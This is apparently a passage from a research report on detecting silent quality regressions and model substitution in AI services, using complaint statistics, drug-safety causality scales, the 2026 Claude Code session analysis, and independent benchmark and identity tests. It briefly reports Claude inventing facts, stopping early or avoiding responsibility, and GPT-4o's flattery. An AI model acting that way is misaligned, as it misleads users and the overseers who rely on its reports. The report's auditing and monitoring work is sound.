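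*Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) describes a method, widely used by European public-health institutes, that estimates the expected count from past trends and seasons. The method gives less weight to past outbreaks, and an improved version leaves out the most recent 26 weeks so that a growing outbreak doesn't become part of the baseline. An AI company would probably need a much shorter gap, since it may have been serving a different model 26 weeks earlier.

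Late reports cause a different problem, because they make recent counts too low. In Samiullah and colleagues' demonstration data, only 9 of the 25 reports about week nine had arrived by the end of week ten. If AI users send half of their complaints on the day of the failure, and the company counts complaints by the date of the failure, it will have only about 122 of the 244 complaints by the end of the larger fault's first day, too few for an alarm. On normal days it will have about 50, so false alarms become rarer, but only because the chart is less sensitive.

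The company can correct for this by dividing the latest count by the share of complaints that normally arrives on the same day. But if a new feedback button raised that share from 50% to 80%, the company would receive 80 of a normal day's 100 complaints that same day. Dividing by the old 50% would give an estimate of 160, enough for a false alarm.

Contagion makes one day's complaints depend on those of earlier days. In a Hawkes model with the parameters used earlier and an average of 100 complaints a day, the standard deviation of a ten-day total is about 63, compared with 32 if complaints were independent. The table's "extra variation" example has about the same standard deviation, so false alarms would come much closer to every few weeks than to every 930 days.

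An alarm caused by contagion or publicity correctly detects a rise in complaints, but that rise isn't evidence of a regression. Disease monitoring has the same problem. During a 2011 outbreak of a dangerous strain of E. coli in Germany, reported infections with Campylobacter, another gut bacterium, also rose. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* attributes this to greater awareness and more testing. Germany recorded positive tests but not the total number of tests, so researchers couldn't adjust for the increase in testing.

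### Searching many subgroups at once

A fault that affects few people may hardly change the total number of complaints, even if it is severe for them. Each of the WeChat services that Jiang and colleagues studied receives more than 20,000 feedback messages a day on average, yet one of the most serious faults drew only 321 messages in total. Even if they had all arrived on one day, they would have raised that day's total by little more than two standard deviations.

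Running a separate chart for every combination of version and symptom would make such faults easier to find. But if each chart produces one false alarm every 930 days, 2,000 charts would produce about two every day.

A tree-based scan statistic searches many overlapping groups of complaints and accounts for how many it searches. An analyst first arranges the complaints in a tree, with all of them at the top and branches below for the app, the coding agent and the API. These branches divide by version, then by hardware or language, and finally by symptom.

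For each branch, the analyst compares the actual number of complaints with the number expected from past data and exposure, for example with the LLR formula above. The branch with the highest LLR is the leading candidate. To judge whether its LLR could be due to chance, the analyst simulates perhaps 999 sets of complaints in which every branch has its normal rate, and notes the highest LLR in each simulated tree. If the real maximum is higher than at least 950 of the simulated maximums, a result that extreme would occur by chance no more than about 5% of the time.

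The smaller fault is much easier to find this way. Suppose the company records which servers handled each session, and the affected 0.8% all went to one group. That group would normally draw 0.8 complaints a day and now draws eight. The LLR is 11.2 for the group but 0.25 for the total. The group would draw eight or more complaints by chance on about one day in 490,000. Even with 1,000 groups of that size, the company would see a chance excess this large only about once in 490 days.

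The scan can therefore detect on the first day a fault that takes CUSUM about 18 days to find in the total, but it needs the right labels. If the company doesn't record which servers answered, the extra complaints will be spread across versions and symptoms. The scan should also count each user once. If the company runs it every day, the threshold must be stricter to also allow for the repeated tests.

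Software companies have used related methods on customer reports. *iDice: Problem Identification for Emerging Issues* (2016) describes a Microsoft tool that looks for attributes shared by reports of a new problem, which can help engineers decide where to start investigating.

### Systems in use

Tencent's *iFeedback* (2019) is an early system for detecting faults from feedback text in real time. It was meant to find problems that server monitoring misses, such as a broken button or an error in another company's service. It tracks how often certain combinations of words appear, flags periods with unusual changes and groups the messages from those periods by problem. In the paper's own evaluation, 76.2% of the system's alarms were real (its precision), and it found 93.2% of the faults (its recall).

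*Smart Issue Detection for Large-Scale Online Service Systems Using Multi-Channel Data* (Chen and Pei, 2024) describes SkyNet, a later system from ByteDance. SkyNet first sorts messages by the problem they describe, using up to 442 detailed labels for one service. For each label, a neural network uses the previous 50 time periods to predict the normal number of messages, and SkyNet raises an alarm when the actual number is too high. It also groups messages that fit no known label and raises an alarm if one group becomes unusually large.

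Chen and Pei tested SkyNet on ten months of past data from a video-sharing platform, a video editor and a camera app. Developers confirmed 2,595 of its 2,790 alarms, a precision of 93.0%. SkyNet also detected 58 of the 62 severe faults that developers had recorded, a recall of 93.5%. These results aren't directly comparable with iFeedback's, because the two systems ran on different services.

Recognising new kinds of problem was essential. SkyNet found 33 of the severe faults with known labels alone, and grouping the unlabelled messages brought this to 52. Posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, revealed the other six. SkyNet raised an alarm from those posts only if enough private feedback described a similar problem.

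An AI company should expect lower recall for silent regressions. Developers already knew about the 62 severe faults, and Chen and Pei assume that people will eventually report any severe fault. That assumption is reasonable for a video app that won't save files, but a slight decline in a model's reasoning may never appear in a list of known faults.

Chen and Pei don't report how long SkyNet took to raise its alarms, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have warned engineers sooner than other methods. For a fault that lasts only days, detection delay could matter as much as recall.

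One of the four severe faults that SkyNet missed occurred during an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to some users and compares them with the rest. The fault was serious for the people it affected, but they were too few to noticeably raise the total number of messages. Chen and Pei conclude that SkyNet could have found it by dividing the complaints by the number of users who had access to the feature.

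## Deciding what caused a complaint wave

A chart or scan can show that complaints about a build have risen too much for chance to explain, but not that the build caused the rise. Drug assessors face the same problem after finding a signal. They read individual reports, look for other causes and check what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug. An AI company can take similar steps, and it can also restore a suspected cause on purpose, which drug assessors can rarely do.

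### Reviewing individual reports

Assessors first need the details of each complaint. According to a summary of FDA advice in GEN (2005), a biotechnology trade publication, a good case report describes the event and the patient's relevant history, and gives the drug's dose, duration and lot number. The AI equivalent of the lot number is the model's build, which few users mention but a company can often find in its records.

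Many assessors then place the report in one of six categories from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which manages VigiBase for the WHO. The last column applies these categories to invented complaints about a coding agent after an update.

| Category | Main criteria | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, a specific and objective event, plausible response to withdrawal, and rechallenge if necessary | Thai characters appear after the update, stop when engineers remove it and return when they restore it |
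| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, reasonable response to withdrawal | Forgetfulness stops when the user goes back to the old version and changes nothing else |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but something else could explain it | Forgetfulness began after the update, but the user's sessions also became longer |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and other causes are plausible | Forgetfulness began a week before the update |
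| Conditional | Assessors need more data | Engineers have the session file but haven't read it |
| Unassessable | Too little or contradictory information, and no way to get more | "It got dumber", from someone who doesn't reply |

Most drug reports end up as "possible" or "probable". UMC advises assessors to start with one of these and see whether the next category up or down fits better. A vague event can never be rated "certain", the top category, even if it returns when the patient takes the drug again, so a complaint that a model "seems lazier" could never be rated "certain" either. UMC also warns that the categories can't prove a link or accurately measure its probability.

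A signal usually needs more than one report. UMC's *Clinical assessment* explains that UMC reviewers judge groups of similar reports by the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 list that includes the strength, consistency and timing of an association. Reports of the same fault on the same build from twenty unconnected users would be good evidence of consistency.

### Scoring a report

*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) uses ten scored questions to judge how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction. An answer of "don't know" always scores zero.

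| Question | Yes | No | AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | +1 | 0 | Has a maker documented this fault before? |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | Did the trouble start after the change reached this user? |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 | Did it improve after a rollback? |
| Did it return when the patient restarted? | +2 | −1 | Did it return when engineers restored the change? |
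| Could anything else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Could new tasks, a plug-in or an outage explain it? |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Did it return after a pretend change? |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | Do logs show that the request met the fault? |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Is it worse at a stronger setting of the change? |
| Did the patient react to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | Did a similar change cause this user the same trouble? |
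| Does objective evidence confirm it? | +1 | 0 | Does a saved session show it? |

A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". For example, an agent might become forgetful after an update (2 points), with a saved session that shows the problem (1) and a recovery after rollback (1). If the user has also ruled out other causes (2), the score is 6, or "probable". If the problem returns with the update and logs show that the requests reached the fault, the score rises to 9. If the user had also switched to longer sessions, which could explain the forgetfulness, the original 6 would drop to 3, or "possible".

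These weights are meant for drugs, and nobody has tested them on AI faults. The question about other causes is especially hard to answer, because one bad output from a model may be due to chance. An investigator should instead score the difference in failure rates between the two versions over many repeated requests.

In the original study, two doctors and four pharmacists assessed 63 published cases. Pairs of assessors agreed on 41% to 57% of cases when they used general definitions, and on 83% to 92% when they used the questions. They disagreed most about whether there were other causes. Naranjo and colleagues recognised that assessors who agree may all be wrong.

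The Naranjo questions work less well for some kinds of harm. LiverTox, a US government reference on drugs and the liver, cites a study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers agreed 45% of the time using these questions and 72% of the time using a scale made for liver injury. AI investigators may likewise need different questions for a memory bug and a routing error.

### Language models as assessors

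Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models can take over some of this work. Lopez and colleagues used four AI agents to gather evidence on 1,562 drug-event pairs. The final categories matched the experts' in 79.4% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.587. The experts had called 867 of the pairs "doubtful", so calling every pair doubtful would have matched them in 55.5% of cases.

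Other causes were again the weak point, with 85.4% agreement but a kappa of only 0.269. A person still assigned the scores after reading the agents' findings. That person was apparently the junior assessor who had drafted the experts' scores, which could have inflated the agreement.

In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 score reports directly. Its categories matched the experts' on 45.0% of 723 reports. Agreement reached 72.0% in an experiment that adjusted temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for each report. But the adjustment relied on a measure of agreement with the experts' answers, which wouldn't exist for a new report.

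Experts gave no points for timing in 99% of cases because the reports lacked treatment dates, but GPT-5.2 often gave the full two points, inferring from context that the drug had come first. A model that sorts AI complaints could make the same mistake by assuming that a problem began after the latest update.

Missing information also limits human assessors. In Lopez and colleagues' sample, only 16 of the 1,562 pairs received the point for improvement after the patient stopped the drug, and none received points for rechallenge (giving the drug again).

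### Rolling back a change and restoring it

Dechallenge means withdrawing a suspected cause to see whether the problem stops, and rechallenge means restoring it to see whether the problem returns. UMC considers rechallenge rarely ethical for drugs because it may harm the patient again. Researchers have done it with statins, where the suspected side effects were mostly mild.

*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes SAMSON, a trial that gave 60 people who had stopped taking statins twelve bottles each, one for each month. Four bottles contained a statin, four a placebo, and four were empty. Participants recorded their symptoms daily in an app. *Statin-related Muscle Toxicity* reports that their symptoms were not significantly worse in statin months than in placebo months.

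The empty bottles show how much patients' symptoms increase from taking any tablet. Suppose symptoms average 10 points with no tablet, 18 with a placebo and 20 with a statin. The placebo then adds 8 points and the statin adds 10, so the "nocebo ratio" is 0.8. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* compares SAMSON with StatinWISE, a trial of 200 patients that tested a statin against a placebo but couldn't measure this ratio because it had no periods without tablets.

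An AI company can run a similar test on a much larger scale. After rolling back a suspected change, it can restore the change for a random sample of users without telling them or the people who grade the sessions. If failures rise only in that sample, the change almost certainly caused them. To measure the effect of expectation, the company could also notify a third group of a change that never happened and compare that group with users who received neither the notice nor the change.

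The company should count failures rather than complaints, because complaints are too rare. If 5% of sessions normally fail and the change raises this to 6%, about 8,200 sessions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If users normally send 100 complaints per million sessions and the change raises this to 120, the company would need about 4.3 million sessions in each group for the same chance. Both figures assume independent sessions, so a test on users with many sessions each would need more.

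Restoring a fault on purpose could make customers lose work or money. A company could ask for volunteers, or run saved requests on both versions in an isolated copy of the system. The second method harms nobody, but it can't show how users would react.

Rolling back a change for everyone at once gives weaker evidence about the cause. Anthropic reversed the last of its three Claude Code changes on April 20, 2026. Three days later it published its explanation and reset all subscribers' usage limits. Fortune reported that some power users had also cancelled their subscriptions. A fall in complaints afterwards could have come from the repairs, the apology, the reset limits or the departure of the unhappiest customers. Reversing the changes for a random half of users first would have separated the effect of the repairs from the effects of the other events.

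A failed rechallenge doesn't rule out a suspected cause either. Anthropic's memory bug, for example, was real but hard to reproduce. Removing suspected causes one at a time can also fail. If two lines in a system prompt each cause the same harm, removing either one leaves the harm in place.

### Comparisons that should show nothing

A negative control is a comparison in which the suspected cause can't have had an effect. If a difference appears anyway, something else must have produced it. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* gives an example from flu vaccine research. Vaccinated older people went to hospital less often than unvaccinated ones during the flu season, but the difference was virtually the same before the season, when there was little flu to prevent. This suggested that healthier people had been more likely to get vaccinated.

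For an AI product, the controls can be platforms, regions or builds that a change didn't reach. Suppose complaints about a coding agent rise from 100 to 180 per million sessions after an update to its harness. Complaints about the same model in the API, which the update didn't touch, rise from 50 to 60. Publicity or user drift could explain that 20% increase, but the same increase in complaints about the coding agent would account for only 20 of the 80 extra complaints per million sessions. The other 60 would need a different explanation.

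An analyst can also use dates on which nothing changed as a control. If complaints rose 30% after an update, the analyst can repeat the comparison around 40 such dates. If six of them show a rise at least as large, such rises are common and the update may not have caused this one. Choosing the dates requires a complete record of changes, which outsiders don't have.

A control is useful only if it shares the bias being checked for. *Negative controls and how to use them* recommends deciding in advance which biases to look for and whether each should raise or lower the result. API customers may read the same news as people who use a coding agent, but their work often differs. *Negative controls* adds that opposing biases can cancel out. If publicity raised API complaints and easier tasks lowered them by the same amount, investigators would see no change and could wrongly conclude that publicity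 had no effect.

### The analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

InfoQ reported that in April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, an engineering director at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis on GitHub of 6,852 Claude Code session files. The files recorded 234,760 tool calls, such as reading or editing a file, between January 30 and April 1. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) also contains the full text. Ben Vanik explains there that Claude produced the report from his data.

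| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The report attributed the decline to reduced reasoning. It also linked the decline to a change in Claude Code, which phased out its display of the model's reasoning between March 5 and March 12. Each block of reasoning also carries a coded signature. The signature's length closely tracked the reasoning's length while both were visible (a correlation of 0.971). From the signatures, the report estimated that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

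Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change" that left the reasoning itself alone. Because saved sessions no longer contained the text, he thought Claude might have misread its absence as a lack of reasoning. He gave two other changes that could have reduced reasoning. On February 9 Opus 4.6 arrived with "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to think, and on March 3 the default effort became medium. (Anthropic later dated the effort change March 4.)

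The report's own figures support Cherny about the hidden reasoning. The estimated median length of the reasoning was about 560 characters just before it began to disappear and about 600 once it was all hidden. Most of the fall in file reads had also happened by then, with the ratio already at 2.8 in the week of February 16. But missing text doesn't explain the estimate from signatures, which showed shorter reasoning while the text was still visible.

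According to the report, Vanik also went from running 1–3 Claude Code sessions at once in February to 5–10 or more in early March, spread over ten projects, which probably left less time to guide each one. The agents had also begun to hand research to helper agents, which made 26% of March's requests. If a helper read a file and the main agent then edited it, the analysis might have counted that as an edit without reading.

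The table applies UMC's categories to the possible causes of the fall in reads per edit. The verdicts are based on the dates and on a comment in the Hacker News thread, in which the report's author said the sessions had run at maximum effort with adaptive thinking off. It is unclear from the comment when those settings began.

| Suspected cause | Date | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking | From February 9 | The main fall came the next week, but the author had switched it off at some point | Possible |
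| Medium effort | From March 3 or 4 | Most of the fall came earlier, and the author chose maximum effort | Unlikely as the main cause |
| Hidden reasoning | March 5 to 12 | Most of the fall came earlier, and reasoning didn't become shorter | Unlikely |
| More sessions at once | Early March | Too late for February's fall | Possible for March |
| Memory bug | March 26 to April 10 | Overlaps only the last week of data | Possible for that week |
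| Length limit | April 16 to 20 | Began after the data end | Ruled out |

The reported symptoms fit Anthropic's three causes, but the dates match much less well. None of the three can explain the fall in February.

Several of the report's supporting figures are weak:

- The first two weeks contain only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the March 8–23 period. The 6.6 also includes the first three days of data, January 30 to February 1, with a ratio of 21.8. In the next two weeks the ratio was 6.3 and 5.2, so the fall is still large without those days.
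- A script that caught Claude stopping early or avoiding responsibility fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But Vanik built the script in response to that behaviour, so the zero may mean only that it didn't exist yet.
- The report gives an 80-fold rise in requests from February to March. Its February figures are 5,608 prompts and 1,498 requests, although each prompt normally needs at least one request. The February records are probably incomplete.
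- The report suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning according to demand, because the gap between the best and worst hours of the day grew from 2.6-fold to 8.8-fold. Without two hours that had only 13 and 50 blocks of reasoning, the later gap is also 2.6-fold.

The analysis is still much better evidence than most complaints. It shows that the agent began to work differently in one heavy user's sessions, and roughly when. A rumour is an unlikely explanation, because the fall in file reads came before the March complaints and a user's expectations don't directly control how many files a model reads. But the analysis doesn't establish that shorter reasoning was the cause, or how much worse the finished code was. It also has no dechallenge, because the data end before Anthropic reversed any of its changes.

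Cherny then examined five sessions from another user and reported in a follow-up that every request had used high effort, so the new default wasn't the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off.

This is good case review, but the user had picked sessions that went badly. To show that skipping the reasoning caused the errors, Anthropic would also need to know how often Claude skipped it and got the answer right. Of two users who tried the suggestion, one noticed a huge improvement, while the other, who had sent in the sessions, still got poor results. Both knew which setting they were using. Anthropic didn't mention adaptive thinking in its April 23 account, so the feature's role remains unresolved.

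In the Hacker News thread, people who used Claude through other harnesses, including GitHub Copilot and one called pi, described a similar decline. Anthropic's harness changes shouldn't have affected them, so these users are a rough negative control. Their complaints could have come from publicity or from a fault that Anthropic didn't find. A few comments in a thread about decline aren't enough evidence to tell which.

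### What each explanation predicts

An investigator can test the four explanations of a complaint wave against one another. The last row applies if a random half of users are switched back to the previous version of the model without being told.

| Evidence | Real regression | Rumour and nocebo effect | User drift | Reporting contagion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Problems start when a change reaches users | Problems seem to start after publicity | Problems usually grow as use changes | Complaints follow publicity, but the problems began on many earlier dates |
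| Symptoms | Often specific, and alike among unconnected users | Vague, or copied from the story | Typical of harder tasks or longer sessions | Real but varied, including old problems |
| Affected subgroups | Users of one build, server group or setting | People who saw the rumour, on any build | People whose work or setup changed | People who saw other complaints, on any build |
| Repeated identical tasks | Scores fall if the tasks trigger the fault | No change | No change | No change |
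| Users unaware of the publicity | More failures and more complaints | No rise | A rise if their use changed too | No rise |
| Response to rollback | Failures fall only in the rolled-back half | No difference between halves | Usually no difference between halves | No difference between halves |

A lab can check every row, although it has to ask users what they have read or infer it from where and when they complained. An auditor with access to the company's records can check the first three rows, but needs the company's help to do a rollback. Without those records, an auditor can still repeat identical tasks, survey people who haven't seen the publicity, and compare platforms.

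An ordinary user can check the dates and symptoms in their own saved sessions and repeat a few old tasks. They can also try a partial rollback by installing an older version of the harness or changing a setting. A script could pick the version at random and reveal it only after the user has graded the results, so that the user's expectations wouldn't affect the grades. However, the user can't roll back the model's weights or the company's servers, so there may still be a regression even if the partial rollback doesn't fix the problem.

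## Checking a signal with independent tests

An outsider who can't roll back a company's servers can still give the product the same tasks every day and count how many it completes. Rumours and changes in users don't affect the count, but it varies by chance, and a fault that affects few requests can take an impractical number of runs to detect. Other tests check only whether a model's output has changed. They can be far cheaper and more sensitive, but they don't show whether the product has got worse.

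### MarginLab's daily runs of Claude Code

MarginLab, an independent testing group, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks every day and publishes the share it completes. Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults prompted the project, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark with 731 public tasks in four programming languages (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). MarginLab selects tasks that models are unlikely to have seen in training.

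The group always installs the latest release of Claude Code and adds no harness of its own, so its results reflect what customers use. But a lower score could come from the harness, the model or the servers. Also running the same tasks on an older release would help to distinguish a fault in the harness from one in the model or servers.

In January 2026 MarginLab reported that the pass rate had fallen from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 655 runs. If each run independently has a 58% chance of passing, the standard error of the average is:

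SE = √[p(1 − p) / n] = √(0.58 × 0.42 / 655) = 1.93 percentage points

About 95% of results should be within 1.96 standard errors, or 3.8 points, of the baseline. A drop of 4 points barely exceeds that margin.

This calculation treats the 58% baseline as exact. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the margin would widen to about 5.4 points and the fall would no longer be significant. A 4-point fall would be significant only if the baseline came from more than 5,000 runs, or over 100 days of testing. Repeating the comparison weakens the result further, as it does with daily complaint counts. A tracker that makes one comparison a month has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

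The margin could also be too wide. Suppose MarginLab repeats the same 50 tasks, and Claude always solves 25 of them, never solves 17 and solves the other eight half the time. The average is still 58%, but only the results on those eight tasks vary from day to day. The margin then shrinks to about 1.5 points, and a 4-point fall would be strong evidence of a change. Results for each task would show which calculation is more accurate.

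An engineer on the Claude Code team then confirmed that a harness fault reached users on January 26 and the team rolled it back on January 28. The engineer didn't say how much it lowered quality. A 4-point fall over 655 runs means about 26 fewer passes than expected. If the runs were spread evenly over a month, two days would include only about 44 of them. Claude would normally pass about 25 of those, so even failing every run on both days could not quite account for the fall.

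However, 655 runs at 50 a day take only about 13 days, so two bad days would include 100 runs. The fault would have to cut the pass rate on those days from 58% to about 32%. A drop that large should stand out in the daily results. The simplest check is to leave out the runs from January 26 to 28 and recalculate. If the rate stays near 54%, the harness fault isn't the main explanation.

MarginLab has since published its thresholds for calling a change significant, which are about 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 (weekly) and 2.3 for 1,400 (monthly), according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. Starting from 13.8 points at 50 runs, the simple formula gives 5.2 at 350 and 2.6 at 1,400, so the weekly and monthly thresholds look slightly too lenient.

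### How many runs a test needs

A margin of error limits false alarms, but a test must also be large enough to catch a real fault. For a comparison with a known baseline, the approximate number of runs is:

n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the normal pass rate and d is the drop in that rate to be detected, both written as decimals. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Halving d quadruples the number of runs needed.

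Suppose a fault halves a 58% pass rate on the requests it reaches. The shares of affected requests below match the start and peak of Claude's misrouting in 2025, but the halving is an assumption.

| Requests affected | Fall in the overall pass rate | Runs needed | Time at 50 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 4.6 points | About 890 | 18 days |
| 0.8% | 0.23 points | About 355,000 | Over 19 years |

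The misrouting stayed near 16% only briefly, so a tracker of MarginLab's size would probably have missed it even at its worst. If the baseline is also uncertain, the tester needs about twice as many runs in each of the two periods.

Cost is the main obstacle. MarginLab's developer estimated that running 50 tasks a day through the API would cost $100 to $150, and used a $200-a-month subscription instead. At that API price of $2 to $3 per task, detecting the larger fault would cost about $1,800 to $2,700, and detecting the smaller one roughly $700,000 to $1.1 million. A co-creator of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would catch the larger fault within a day, but the smaller one would still take four to eight months.

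Easier tasks can reduce the number of runs a tracker needs. If Claude normally solved 95% of the tasks and the fault still halved its success on affected requests, about 100 runs would be enough to detect the larger fault, because results would vary less by chance and the success rate on affected requests would fall further. But a fault that weakens only long chains of reasoning might not affect easy tasks, so a tracker needs hard ones too.

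These calculations assume that runs are independent. With Claude's "sticky" routing in 2025, a tracker's runs on a given day might all have reached a faulty server or all missed it.

Another public tracker, AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 4.5 Benchmark & Live Performance Score (2026)*, uses the running-sum method CUSUM to separate a lasting decline from daily noise. Its headline score gives coding half the weight and splits the rest equally between reasoning and tool use, so an 8-point fall in tool use would lower the headline score by only 2 points.

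In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown plots the two agents' daily results like share prices, with each mark running from the previous day's pass rate to the current day's. At 50 runs a day, the pass rates on two neighbouring days could easily differ by up to 19 points even if the product hadn't changed. Testing two companies' agents on the same tasks is still a useful control, because a simultaneous fall in both could point to a problem with the test itself.

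### Testing whether an API serves the same model

Identity tests check whether a model's answers still come from the same probability distribution. They can be more sensitive than benchmarks because they count a change in wording as a difference even if both answers are correct.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early version. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a reference model and from the API under suspicion. The reference can be a published copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date. The test then counts how often two answers to a prompt have the same token in the same position:

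distance = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the API) − 2 × (average match between them)

Suppose two reference answers match in 12 of 50 positions on average, two API answers also match in 12, and a reference answer and an API answer match in only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could produce a distance that large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time.

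With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against models whose weights were stored at lower precision to save computing power and models that carried a hidden statistical watermark. It was much weaker when the change in precision was small. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a company's service for one of four Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. The test flagged eleven as different from the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would account for only one or two.

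Token probabilities give more information than the tokens themselves. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the method compares averages over repeated requests.

The team tested it on 290 altered versions of five open models and measured accuracy as the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

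| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The algebra questions did nearly as well as the token probabilities, and the margins of error overlap. The big difference is cost. At 14 cents a year, anyone could check hundreds of endpoints every hour.

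The team did this for 189 endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The team could not confirm these changes. Two providers didn't reply to its questions about earlier suspected changes, and two others declined to give details. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service divided text into tokens. The method's reach is also limited because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned token probabilities.

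*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's output. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the likeliest token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny calculation differences can lead to either one. Even a small change to the model can break the tie. The tester finds such prompts by sending many short ones three times each and keeping those that get different answers.

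The tester then sends five of these prompts three times each at every check. If the original model is equally likely to pick either token, it has a one in four chance of giving the same answer all three times to one prompt. The chance that this happens on all five is about one in 1,000, so a model that suddenly starts giving the same answer every time to each prompt has probably changed.

The method reached an accuracy of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The team also monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected an older Mistral model to a different one. The method fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the model's first token.

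All these tests work best when the change affects every request. A provider that sends only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch, especially since honest providers also use different settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by scoring how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. The method first adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, such as a different temperature, and then counts the answers that are still unusually surprising.

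When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute model, this audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints that served the claimed model, and each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. It was much less sensitive when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one setting it almost never detected that substitution, even with 400 requests. The audit also requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used on Claude or other closed models.

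Some tests compare what models know or do. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge to check companies that resell access to other companies' models. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, with no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. With only 16 checks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%. The test also uses the maker's own API as its reference, so it can't detect a fault the maker introduced there unless someone saved earlier answers. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model chooses each available tool, which is closer to how people use coding agents.

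Unless the model's weights are published, each of these methods requires answers collected before the suspected change. An outsider who starts testing after a wave of complaints begins may be too late to collect them.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A 2023 dispute showed why a changed answer is not always worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took these results as proof that GPT-4 had become worse.

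The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the original test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", whatever the number. Both would have scored about 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. The programming test was also flawed, because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the grader tried to run them as part of the code. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the tests didn't show a loss of ability.

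Chauvin and colleagues point out that Chen's team had compared two openly different versions, so the dispute wasn't about a silent change to one version either. Still, a change in behaviour can do harm. If a company's software directly ran code written by GPT-4, it would have stopped working, even if the code inside the formatting marks was as good as before.

Investigators can often tell a change in behavior from a loss of ability by grading the saved answers again. If removing the formatting restores the old score, the model can still write the code. If small changes to the prompt restore it, the model probably still has the ability, though users who don't know the new wording will get worse results. An identity test can't make this distinction because it would flag both a harmless change of style and a serious loss of reasoning.

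### Which faults the tests would have missed

The table applies both kinds of test to faults from the earlier complaint waves.

| Fault | Daily coding tasks in the product | Identity tests through the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | No, unless its code also got worse | Yes, if the API used the new weights |
| Misrouting of 0.8% of Claude requests | No, too few runs would meet it | Unlikely, since 200 requests would include one or two |
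| Bug that dropped Claude's likeliest next token | Only if it struck often | Perhaps from the output, but not from probabilities calculated before the faulty step |
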